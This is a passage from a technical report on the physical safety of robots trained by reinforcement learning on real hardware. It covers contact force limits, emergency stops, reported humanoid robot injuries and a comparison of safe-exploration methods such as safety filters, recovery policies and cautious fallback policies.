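The last column of the table gives the speed, calculated with the same model, at which a 5-kilogram part hitting a body part that cannot move away produces a peak equal to the short-term limit. The head has only one limit, so the column uses that.

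| Body part | Stiffness (N/mm) | Limit in a squeeze (N) | Limit in a brief blow (N) | Speed at which the peak reaches the limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 75 | 65 | No higher limit | 0.11 |
| Forehead | 150 | 130 | No higher limit | 0.15 |
| Hand and fingers | 75 | 140 | 280 | 0.46 |
| Lower leg | 60 | 130 | 260 | 0.47 |
| Chest | 25 | 140 | 280 | 0.79 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 110 | 220 | 0.98 |

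Lighter parts can move faster, and for a 1-kilogram part every speed in the table is about 2.2 times as high. Even so, the limits for the face are hard to meet near a robot's moving leg or arm, and DGUV advises designers to rule out contact with the head. They can do this for a table-mounted arm by restricting where it moves, but a person who bends down to pick up a robot from the floor brings their head within its range.

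A blow also has to stay within a pressure limit. If the 200 newtons act on a metal edge with an area of 0.2 square centimetres, the pressure is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. The limit for a brief blow to the back of the hand is about 400. A bracket or a protruding screw can therefore push an otherwise acceptable blow over the pressure limit.

Exceeding a limit in ISO/TS 15066 does not necessarily cause a serious injury. The pressure limits come from a study of 100 people and mark the point where pressure begins to hurt. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep injuries below the lowest grade of a standard medical severity scale. DGUV considers them conservative, but the evidence behind them is thin. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, by Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, describes most of the limits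 in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary.

ISO/TS 15066 adopted DGUV's values, and most of its requirements have since moved into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. The current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), puts the contact limits in an annex that ISO classifies as informative, so they are guidance, not requirements. The limit for a squeezed hand is still 140 newtons, according to the gripper manufacturer Robotiq. A revision of the underlying data began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN.

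Neither document covers household robots. ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer products and places open to the public, and ISO/TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots, though ISO notes that its principles may be useful elsewhere. The limits are therefore only a point of comparison for a quadruped learning in a living room.

Limits on contact force are harder to check on a robot that is still learning. DGUV's procedure is to identify the likely contacts along the robot's planned path, measure the worst of them, and measure again if the program changes. A learning robot has no planned path, and its program may change after every action. Engineers therefore have to assume the greatest speed and force that the robot's safety functions permit. A policy that usually moves the robot gently does not protect people unless something the policy cannot override also limits the robot's speed.

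### Why people cannot get out of the way in time

People avoid collisions with machines and with each other largely by predicting movement. A factory arm repeats the same cycle, and a person walking towards a door will probably keep walking. A robot driven by noise that is independent at each time step gives no such clues. Noise that is correlated over time makes the robot's next movement easier to guess, but watching its earlier attempts helps little if its policy has changed since.

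A motionless robot can also be dangerous, because during a random warm-up a leg can go from rest to a full swing without any preparatory movement. An experimenter cannot tell by looking whether the robot has finished, is waiting for a message or is about to draw its next random action.

Suppose a person needs half a second to notice a dangerous movement and press a button. People can react in about a quarter of a second when they are waiting for a single known signal, but here they must first decide whether the movement is dangerous at all. If the robot then brakes with a constant deceleration b, it travels

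d = v t + v² / (2b)

where t is the reaction time. At 1 metre per second, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the robot moves 50 centimetres before anyone presses the button and another 10 while it brakes. A robot that takes 20 actions a second has by then taken ten actions that nobody could influence.

Distance is the better protection from an arm fixed to a table, because a person who stays beyond its full reach, plus the distance it might throw an object, does not need to react. A mobile robot can move beyond any such zone, so it needs walls, a tether or a speed limit. The area where a robot has moved so far is not a safe guide to where it will go next, since exploration is meant to take it to new places.

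A fall allows even less time. By the rule from the previous section, a humanoid with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the ground tilts from 10 degrees, which an observer might notice, to 30 degrees in roughly a third of a second. Someone nearby may well reach out to catch the robot in that time, as most people would for a falling person.

### When a stop button makes the robot fall

The effect of cutting the power to an erratic robot depends on how the robot is built. Many industrial arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off. The brakes stop the arm from falling, but they may also keep a person's hand trapped. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) therefore requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

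Most legged robots need motor torque to stand. If such a robot loses power and has no brakes, its joints go limp and it collapses, possibly onto the person trying to steady it. The fall of the earlier 60-kilogram humanoid releases about 470 joules, compared with about 0.27 joules in the collision with the free hand. Even at rest, the humanoid weighs about 590 newtons, well above the 220 newtons that DGUV allows in a squeeze of the thigh, the highest limit for any body part. The floor would normally carry part of that weight, but perhaps not if the robot lands across someone's leg.

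A gentler stop keeps the motors on and changes what they do. In the low-level controller from the start of the report, the software can set Kp, the strength of the pull towards the target, to zero. Only the damping remains:

τ = −Kd q̇

A damping stop prevents the policy from moving the joints and makes the motors resist motion, as if the joints were turning in thick oil. The robot then sinks to the ground more slowly than it would with the power off, but it can still topple sideways. A damping stop also relies on working motors and electronics, so engineers need a full power cut in case those fail. An overhead harness would let them cut the power without dropping the robot, but it restricts movement.

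Cutting the power is the better choice when a robot is already lying on its back, because it can't fall any further. However, pressing a button on the robot's body requires somebody to reach between moving limbs, and a wireless button stops working if the connection fails. Engineers can guard against a lost connection by having the robot stop whenever it no longer receives a regular signal, but then every brief dropout interrupts training.

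### The G1 that kicked a man in the nose

In February 2026, a video spread online of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot falling over while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be the operator tried to catch the robot as it tipped. It thrashed on the ground and hit him in the nose, and the video later shows him squatting with a nosebleed. Futurism (2026) reproduces a post of 18 February that shared the footage. The post also claims a possible fracture, which the footage does not confirm.

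Eren Chen, who wrote the post, claims to work for Booster Robotics, a competing manufacturer. He blamed Unitree's reinforcement learning, writing that the robot was "trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Futurism finds this plausible because other videos show G1s thrashing their limbs after falling, though not every fallen G1 does so. Chen has a commercial reason to criticise Unitree, and he presented no logs or software to support his explanation.

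His explanation also implies that the robot was not learning at the time, because the policy he describes had finished training. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers of this kind for the same model of robot, the G1. They were trained in simulation and then installed on a G1, which stood up smoothly indoors and outdoors. The paper does not cover Unitree's own software, but it shows that a G1 can learn to stand up without thrashing on a real floor.

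If Chen is right, the kick resembles the case of the box-moving robot that knocks over a vase. A reward for standing up quickly, with no penalty for hitting people, does not train the robot to keep its feet away from someone's face. The man's attempt to catch the robot may also have put it in a state that its training never covered. Practice without people nearby would correct neither problem. The accident is therefore evidence that a robot's thrashing limbs can injure someone who steps in, whether or not the robot is still learning, but it does not show that early exploration caused this injury.

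The same distinction matters for other widely shared injuries. In one video, a G1 kicked an engineer in the groin while copying his own martial-arts kick, which it tracked through his motion-capture suit, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*. At a public show in the Chinese province of Shaanxi in March 2026, a Unitree robot swinging its arms spun round and struck a boy in the face (Mint, 2026). The cause of this second accident is less clear, but Mint doesn't mention any learning in progress.

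### The robot that thrashed on the floor in Beijing

On 20 August 2026, footage from the World Robot Conference in Beijing showed a humanoid on its back, thrashing its arms and legs while staff tried to hold it down. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) attributes the footage to a video report by the Chinese news portal Cnwest.

The cause is much less certain. NDTV (2026) writes that the remote-control connection "reportedly failed" before the robot fell, and embeds a social media post making the same claim. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026), citing unspecified reports, also attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction after a lost connection. Neither article names the manufacturer or quotes an engineer who examined the machine. If both rely on the same posts,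 their agreement adds little evidence.

A lost connection would not by itself explain the thrashing, but it might have prevented the operators from stopping a policy that was already running, such as one for getting up, or triggered a faulty fallback routine. A broken sensor could also produce violent corrections. The video is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

The robot was performing a demonstration, and nothing in the coverage suggests that it was learning. The reported fault concerns communication. The incident is more useful as evidence about stopping a robot. Observers saw several people struggle with a machine that they apparently could not switch off at once, even though it was already on the floor and cutting the power could not have made it fall. A laboratory that trains a physical robot needs a stop that works when the robot is on the floor, because a learning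 robot may spend much of its first hour on its back.

### The allegations against Figure AI

The most serious claims about a humanoid's strength come from a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI. He filed it against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns.

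Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, which draws on reporting by CNBC, summarises Gruendel's allegations against Figure AI. Gruendel says he tested impacts from the company's Figure 02 robot and measured them at twenty times the threshold of pain. He estimated the robot's force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. He also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* reports the same dispute, so it does not independently confirm the tests or the near miss.

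The impact figure is physically possible. Landymore does not specify which pain threshold Gruendel used. If it was close to DGUV's 130-newton limit for the forehead, twenty times that is 2,600 newtons. In the simple contact model, a 5-kilogram part hitting a fixed sensor as stiff as a forehead would produce this force at about 3 metres per second. A strong robot arm could plausibly move that fast. This calculation is not evidence that Figure's robot did so, or that it would in normal use.

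The accounts describe the punch as a malfunction and do not mention whether the robot was learning. The cause could have been a software error, a hardware fault, a mistaken command or a poorly behaved policy. Whatever the cause, the impact tests are relevant to learning because they show what the robot's body can do. If a robot's motors can produce a movement that breaks a skull, an untrained policy with full control of those motors can command that movement by chance.

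DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, adds Gruendel's allegations that Figure AI had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses and had discontinued safety certification efforts. He had recommended maintaining a certified emergency stop. If he is right about the records, even the company could not have counted how often its robots nearly hurt someone.

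### Injuries during training itself

None of these public accounts describes a robot that hit someone while learning on its own hardware. Ibarz and colleagues describe the closest documented harm, which is back pain from manual resets.

None of these incidents is a training injury, but that is weak evidence about the risk. Crowds film demonstrations and videos of failures spread quickly, while a laboratory may have only one experimenter present, and a bruised hand would rarely make the news. Research papers usually report success rates, training times and sometimes falls, but someone may have been hurt even if the paper does not mention it.

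A short period without injuries is weak evidence that a robot is safe. If nobody is hurt in n hours, and the risk is the same in every hour, the 95% upper confidence limit on the injury rate is about 3/n per hour. Even if nobody was hurt during the Open Ant's 20 hours of learning, for example, the rate could still be as high as about one injury every seven hours. After 1,000 hours without an injury, it could still be as high as about six injuries in a 2,000-hour working year.

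A longer record would mainly cover the robots that researchers chose to train, such as the Open Ant and the Minitaur, which are small walkers, or arms confined to the space above a bin. A decade without injuries from these machines would be good evidence that those set-ups are safe to repeat, but almost no evidence about the safety of a 60-kilogram humanoid learning from scratch in a kitchen.

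## Keeping the learner out of dangerous states

Engineers cannot wait for a long injury record before deciding whether to let a robot learn on its own hardware, so they try to keep it out of dangerous states from the start, an approach called safe exploration. Researchers use the term for methods that offer very different levels of protection. A robot described as exploring safely may never hit anything, or it may fall thousands of times.

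### Four promises with one name

Suppose the designers have declared a fall to be a constraint violation, and an episode is one attempt at the task. A method for safe exploration may then come with any of these promises:

| Promise | Example | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Few violations on average | At most 0.01 falls per episode | Ten expected falls in 1,000 episodes |
| Violations below a stated probability | At most a 5% chance of any fall during training | A fall in one training run out of 20 |
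| No violation at any step | The robot never falls | No falls, as long as the method's assumptions hold |
| No violations once training ends | The finished policy does not fall | Any number of falls during training |

A safety guarantee that covers only the finished policy suits training in simulation, where falls do no damage, but it does not protect a physical robot early in training. Some researchers set no limit on safety violations and aim for as few as possible. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) call this violation minimisation in *SafeExplorer*. It is a weaker form of a guarantee that limits average violations.

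### What a limit on the average leaves open

A common starting point is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the learner has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(t)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many episodes, r(t) is the reward at step t, and c(t) is a cost, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. γ is the discount factor, as in the value function, and d is the limit. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note that a separate limit prevents a learner from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. If a fall only subtracted 5 points from the reward, a lunge that earned 6 points but ended in a fall would still gain the robot 1 point.

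The limit applies only to an average. If the limit d is 0.01 falls per episode and there is no discounting, a robot that falls in 1% of its episodes meets the limit, but its chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a fall is about one in 23,000.

Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the cost. A policy with a 7% chance of falling at that step, and no other risk, would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.01.

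Standard algorithms may exceed even this limit while they learn. Many of them maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjust the price λ after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))

where C is the average cost just measured and η is a step size. The price rises only when the robot has exceeded the limit, so the algorithm finds the right price for falling by letting the robot fall. According to Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, many such algorithms ensure safety only once learning has converged, which is the promise about the finished policy.

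Algorithms designed to limit falls sometimes exceed the limit they are given. Daneshmand and colleagues tested two standard ones, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Both met the limit on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that moves in two dimensions, but not on a four-legged "ant" or a model of the Unitree Go1 quadruped. On the Go1, CPO settled at 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times the limit, and caused more falls in total than ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which had no limit.

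### A speed limit that tightens near the wall

A safety filter checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out, and changes the action if it would lead to a violation. One way to build a filter is with a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter permits only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

so h may shrink quickly when it is large but must level off as it approaches zero.

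For a wheeled robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall, here written d. If the approach speed is v, the distance shrinks at the rate v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ αd

With α = 2 per second and d = 0.1 metres, the robot may approach the wall at up to 0.2 metres per second. If an untrained policy outputs 0.5, the filter sends 0.2 to the motors. If the policy commands 0.1, or motion away from the wall, the filter changes nothing. At 20 actions a second, a robot that always drives at the limit covers a tenth of the remaining distance in each step, so it keeps getting closer without touching the wall.

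The filter guarantees that no step violates the constraint, however erratic the policy is, but only if the information it is given is accurate. For example, it needs the distance to the wall. If the sensor overestimates that distance by 5 centimetres, the filter still allows the robot to hit the wall at 0.1 metres per second. Subtracting 5 centimetres from every reading prevents this, provided that the maximum error is known beforehand.

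The filter must also account for how quickly the robot can brake. To follow the speed limit towards the wall, the robot must decelerate at α²d. This is only 0.4 m/s² at 10 centimetres from the wall, but at 1 metre the filter permits a speed of 2 m/s and requires a deceleration of 4 m/s². If a slippery floor limits braking to 1 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s from that distance needs 2 metres to stop and hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. An engineer can choose a smaller α, but must first estimate the worst grip the robot will meet. A filter for a more complicated hazard, such as tipping over, needs a model of the robot's balance.

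A policy can also learn to respect the safety constraints itself by training with a filter. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) applies a filter during training and adds a reward term that favours safe actions. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter running. The method is meant to keep every step safe during training. Once the filter is removed, safety depends on the finished policy alone, and nothing corrects that policy in a situation it has not learned to handle.

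### Commands that cannot break the limits

Engineers can also map the policy's outputs so that each one corresponds to a permitted movement, which leaves the software no forbidden actions to correct.

Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, keeps robot joints within limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For each joint, the software calculates the lowest and highest trajectories that the limits allow over the next time step, and the policy's action selects a trajectory in that range. If the limits allow a joint to reach any speed between 0.3 and 0.5 radians per second by the end of the step, an action of −1 could mean 0.3, an action of +1 could mean 0.5, and an action of 0 could mean the midpoint. Even a warm-up with random actions would respect the limits, and its movements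 would be smoother.

A robot arm can hit a table even while staying within its joint limits. Kiemel's software therefore simulates carrying out each proposed movement and then braking to a halt. If the robot could not stop in time, the software makes it brake instead of carrying out the movement. The robot always has a tested way to stop, which serves the same purpose as the route home in Moldovan and Abbeel's work on Mars rovers. Kiemel shows that this strictly prevents collisions with fixed obstacles and between the robot's own parts, and reports successful experiments on a real industrial robot.

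The strict guarantee does not cover moving obstacles. For those, Kiemel trains a separate network to estimate the risk of an action, which reduces collisions but does not rule them out. Braking to avoid danger also requires a stable base, which a walking robot does not have mid-stride.

Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) illustrates another version of the idea, ATACOM, with a point on a sphere. If the point only moves along the surface, it stays on the sphere, whichever direction a random policy picks. Engineers write the robot's constraints as equations that define such a surface, and the policy chooses only among directions along it. For a limit such as "stay at least 5 centimetres from the edge", they add a variable that measures how much room is left, which turns the inequality into an equation.

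Real controllers move the robot in small straight steps, which end slightly off a curved surface. On a sphere with a radius of 1 metre, a step of 1 centimetre ends about 0.05 millimetres above the surface. At 20 steps a second without any correction, these errors would add up to nearly 6 centimetres within a minute. ATACOM therefore keeps steering the robot back to the surface. The remaining violations can be made very small but not zero, so the constraints hold only approximately at each step.

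The method was tested on simulated air hockey, with a flat model of a robot and a model of a KUKA arm. It requires the robot's geometry and either a model of its dynamics or a controller that follows commands accurately. An acknowledged limitation is that the method checks one step at a time, so a robot may obey every constraint until moving obstacles leave it nowhere to go.

### Google's robot with a second controller

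A walking robot needs a backup that does more than stop it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues paired the learner with a recovery policy, a separate controller that takes over near danger and steadies the robot. They used this setup on a Unitree A1 at Google.

The switch depends on a set of states called the safety trigger set. On the A1, the recovery policy took over when the body was lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30, tilted by more than 0.26 radians (15 degrees), or moved or rolled sideways too fast. The robot could still recover from most of these states. In the full method, the recovery policy keeps control until a simplified model of the robot predicts that the learner's next actions will not trigger it again. The learner loses a point of reward for every step under the recovery policy's control, so training favours actions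 that avoid triggering it.

Yang and colleagues trained three skills on the physical robot:

| Task | Training time | Falls | Steps controlled by the recovery policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with little energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% later | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| "Catwalk" with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first batch | Feet 9 centimetres apart, 41% closer than normal |
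| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% later | Up to four hops in a row |

The paper reports fewer than five falls in the balancing task, and Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, reports four. The reward rose in all three tasks, but the balancing robot still spent two thirds of its time under the recovery policy's control.

The comparison methods, which had no recovery policy, could not complete ten attempts without a fall. An earlier recovery method also avoided falls on the catwalk, but its recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the first batch, so the learner had little to learn from.

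Google's robot could already walk, though. The learner chose features of the gait, such as stepping frequency and foot placement, and a conventional controller converted them into motor torques. Yang and colleagues write that they trained two of the tasks from scratch, but this applies only to the part that adjusted the existing walk. They trained the balancing policy in simulation first. The A1 that Smith and colleagues trained had to learn even how to move its joints, so Google's experiment does not show that a recovery policy could have kept that robot upright.

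Nor did the physical runs test the prediction step. For lack of computing power, the recovery policy on the real robot simply kept control for one second. Yang and colleagues studied the prediction on the catwalk in simulation, where one step lasted 0.016 seconds:

| Steps predicted | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 5 | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
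| 10 | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 15 | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 20 | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

Looking further ahead reduced falls but led to more interventions. Making the trigger stricter was less effective. Halving the permitted sideways speed and roll rate reduced the reward from 1,575 to 677, while the number of falls changed by less than it varied between runs.

The 335 falls in the middle row came from 13,600 attempts, a rate of about 2.5%. The method therefore belongs with those that promise few violations on average, although Yang's stated goal is a robot that never falls. The two hardware runs had no falls, but they total only 74 minutes, too short to support a stronger claim. By the earlier calculation for injuries, the true rate could still be as high as one fall every 25 minutes.

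### When the recovery policy is unreliable

A recovery policy also complicates learning, because the robot sometimes executes actions the learner did not choose. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to high returns. If the recovery policy rescues the robot and the software records the learner's action for that step, PPO credits that action for the rescue even though the robot never executed it.

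Daneshmand and colleagues correct this in SafeExplorer, which they published in July 2026. Their update follows

E[Σ m(t) ∇log π(a(t) | s(t)) · R]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s, ∇ is the direction in which to change the network to raise it, and R is the return of the whole episode. The factor m(t) is 1 while the learner is in control and 0 while the recovery policy is. A rescue therefore still affects R, but the learner gets neither credit nor blame for the recovery policy's actions. In addition, SafeExplorer trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only in rescues that worked.

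They tested it only in simulation, with ten runs of 8 million steps for the cheetah and the ant and 16 million for the Go1. The table gives the average number of falls during training:

| Method | Cheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| Recovery with the reward penalty from Yang and colleagues | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
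| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by a factor of 21 to 255 compared with PPO, and its final reward was about as high or higher. On the ant, CPO had as few falls as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward. Daneshmand and colleagues transferred only the data handling from Google's system to their own set-up, so the row for Yang and colleagues' penalty does not test the whole system.

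The ant's recovery policy was the weakest of the three. When tested from states where the robot had needed help, it succeeded in 70% to 91% of cases, compared with at least 97% on the other robots. With the borrowed penalty rule, the ant fell more often than with no recovery policy. All ten runs that imitated successful rescues reached the target reward, but no version without this feature did so in more than two runs. Even with the recovery policy switched off after training, the SafeExplorer ant fell about a tenth as often as the PPO ant.

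The large reductions in falls assume that a recovery policy already exists. Daneshmand and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, and the robots fell during that training too. If those falls are all counted toward a single learning run, the reductions shrink to a factor of 21.3 for the cheetah, 2.0 for the ant and 2.8 for the Go1. For the ant, this implies roughly 18,000 falls before the main training began. Engineers can spread these falls over many later runs by reusing the recovery policy. They can also avoid them on hardware by training the policy in simulation, but only if it then works on the real robot.

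A poor enough recovery policy is worse than none. On a simulated two-legged walker, such policies caused about three times as many falls as PPO and kept the robot from learning its task. The researchers recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it. On hardware, this measurement requires bringing the robot close to a fall many times.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

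A robot can also start with a policy that already performs the whole task, slowly and cautiously, and depart from it only when that seems safe enough. In SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues' version of this approach, the software checks each action before the robot takes it. It adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the new action and then returning to the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit d, the robot may take the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

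Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 4, and discounting is negligible. The robot may try an action with an estimated further cost of 5, but not one with an estimate of 7. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty. SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the robot's motion and increases this margin where their predictions differ. An untried manoeuvre therefore has a high estimated cost until the robot has gathered data about similar ones.

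The robot practises bolder behaviour inside this learned model, where a collision does no damage. Each practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still collect. The learner therefore benefits from avoiding the takeover only if it can gain more reward than that estimate. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it towards experiences that improve the model.

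Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within d in every episode. The probability accounts for the risk that the model is wrong, but the limit applies to an average, so a single unlucky episode may exceed it. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the robot's motion changes smoothly with known bounds, and that the model's stated uncertainty is accurate. Neural networks are not guaranteed to have these properties, although the researchers found the networks' uncertainty estimates reliable in practice.

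In a test of SOOPER, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, taking 60 actions a second. SOOPER's cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of that policy, and the average measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

### Planning for many possible robots

Vignola and colleagues use uncertainty differently. Their method, SBSRL, draws M sample models of how the robot might behave, all consistent with the data so far. A policy may control the robot only if

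J(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every model f_m

where J is the expected cost of policy π if the robot behaves like model f_m, and Δ is a safety margin. If a sharp turn is safe in nine models and hits a tyre in the tenth, the car does not try it. As data accumulates, the models become more alike and the set of permitted policies grows. SBSRL also requires each policy to pass through enough uncertain states to teach the robot something. When no safe policy does, exploration ends.

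The method again guarantees, with a stated probability, that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof requires at least one sample to closely resemble the real robot, which can take a great many samples. Suppose a sample has a 50% chance of being close enough on each number that describes the robot's state. For a 95% chance that at least one sample is close enough on every number, a robot described by one number needs 5 samples, and a robot described by 12 needs about 12,300. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large but report that far fewer were enough in practice.

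Tests of SBSRL also used a race car, with the first model trained on recorded drives of the real car. Over three runs, SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within its limit on the energy that the car lost in collisions with the tyres. Staying within that limit does not necessarily mean that the car never touched a tyre. A version that checked only the average prediction of its networks lost more energy in collisions during training.

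The two studies share four authors and test nearly the same task, so they support each other less than they seem to. A car is also relatively easy to keep out of dangerous states, because it can brake and wait. Both methods still need someone or something to reset the robot between episodes.

### Eight hours of polishing with five failures

Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, let a learner and a hand-written controller share control of a Franka arm, which polished a 3D-printed bridge. The action was a weighted average:

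a = (1 − λ) · a_controller + λ · a_learner

The weight on the learner's action, λ, ranged from 0 to 1 and was lower when several value functions differed more in their estimates of that action's value. If λ is 0.2, and the controller commands 1 centimetre forwards while the learner commands 1 centimetre backwards, the tool's target moves 0.6 centimetres forwards, so the learner's erratic action shortens the movement but doesn't reverse it.

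The arm polished well after eight hours of training, with five failures. The software recorded a failure and ended the attempt if the tool moved outside a box around the workpiece, tilted too far, moved too fast or pressed too hard, so a failure did not necessarily mean damage. The method does not guarantee that violations won't happen, so it belongs with those that aim for few violations.

Cramer and colleagues did not train the physical arm without the controller, but they made that comparison in simulation over 2.5 million steps:

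| Method | Failures | Learned to polish |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, attempts continue after a violation | 6,632 | Yes |
| SAC, attempts end at a violation | 3,237 | No |
| Learner and controller combined | 56 | Yes |

The combination reduced failures by a factor of about 118 compared with the SAC learner that also mastered the task. This is closer to two orders of magnitude than the three reported in the paper. Ending each attempt at the first violation left SAC unsafe and kept it from learning, because random motion seldom got far along the path before breaking a limit.

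On the real arm, the weight initially jumped so much from step to step that the tool chattered. The researchers averaged the disagreement over ten steps to smooth it. They also limited the learner's influence more strictly. In the successful controller, λ stayed around 0.2, so the hand-written controller still supplied about 80% of each action. Further training did not improve the result, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a robot can learn a safe correction to a working controller than that it can learn the skill itself.

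### Can a robot know danger without meeting it?

The main objection to safe exploration is that a robot can avoid danger only if it has information about where the danger lies, which requires a model, a safe controller to start from, or experience of failure. Vignola and colleagues agree that the problem is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy as safe. Daneshmand and colleagues also accept that no method can guarantee safety at every step without prior knowledge of how the robot moves.

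The earlier example of two exits, one of them a trap, shows why. If the robot has sensed nothing that distinguishes the exits, no rule for choosing between them can guarantee a better than even chance of avoiding the trap. Doing nothing is not always safe either, because some legged robots collapse without motor torque.

The methods bear this out. Those that protect the robot from the first attempt all start with considerable knowledge:

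| Method | Promise | Knowledge at the start |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, PPO-Lagrangian | No more than the permitted violations once training ends | None, so the learner has to fail first |
| Control barrier filter | No violation at any step | Position of the hazard and how the robot responds to commands |
| Kiemel's braking check | No violation at any step, for fixed obstacles | Shape of the robot and its surroundings |
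| ATACOM | Almost no violation at any step | The robot's geometry and equations for the constraints |
| Google's recovery policy | Few violations | Walking controller, stabilising controller and tuned trigger |
| SafeExplorer | Few violations | Trained recovery policy |
| SOOPER, SBSRL | Expected cost within a limit, with a stated probability | Safe starting policy and a model with reliable uncertainty |
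| Cramer and colleagues' combined controller | Few violations | Hand-written polishing controller |

Some of this knowledge came from failure or the risk of it. Yang and colleagues tuned the A1's trigger on the real robot while a random policy controlled it, and they do not report how many times the robot fell during tuning. The four falls they count in the three tasks all came afterwards.

The objection therefore rules out safe learning only for a robot that starts with no knowledge. Other robots can still learn safely, because the knowledge needed to stay safe can be much simpler than the skill being learned. An engineer can give an arm a map of its table and a way to brake without knowing how hard the arm should press on a curved surface. The race car's cautious policy was good enough to avoid costly collisions, though it earned only half the reward that the car later achieved. In such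 cases, a crude model or a mediocre controller protects the robot while it learns the skill.

Safety filters and recovery policies work less well when the robot's safety and success depend on the same unknown. Smith and colleagues' A1 learned to walk on deep bark, where its balance depended on how the bark gave way under each foot. A model accurate enough to predict its falls would have needed to include much of what the robot was there to learn. Not knowing how unfamiliar ground will behave is a reason to train a legged robot on hardware, but it also makes the filter or recovery policy less reliable. A very cautious trigger would compensate, but it would also keep the robot from trying much.

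Like the condition that a robot can return home, these methods guard only against dangers that somebody has listed. A recovery policy that keeps a quadruped upright may do so by stepping on someone's foot. Engineers can make the list nearly complete in a laboratory by clearing the floor, but the dangers in a home change whenever somebody puts something down.

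## Shortening or skipping the untrained stage

The less time a robot spends moving without a skill, the fewer dangers its designers have to foresee. They can shorten that time by making the robot learn faster, or give it a skill before it first moves, using a simulator, a human teacher or a large pretrained model. They can also support its body while it learns. None of these approaches eliminates erratic behaviour on the hardware, and most require practice or labour elsewhere.

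### Walking from scratch in 20 minutes or an hour

In 2022, Smith and colleagues trained an A1 robot to walk without a simulator, demonstrations or ready-made movements, although several earlier papers had argued that robots need such help. It learned within about 20 minutes in each of four runs on flat ground, largely because the software learned more from each movement. A learning algorithm can update its value function many times between actions, but repeated training on little data tends to make its value estimates too high. In simulation, ordinary SAC with 20 updates per action needed about 30,000 steps, or roughly half an hour of data, to reach the target speed. Adding layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network on a steady scale, cut this by at least 5,000 steps.

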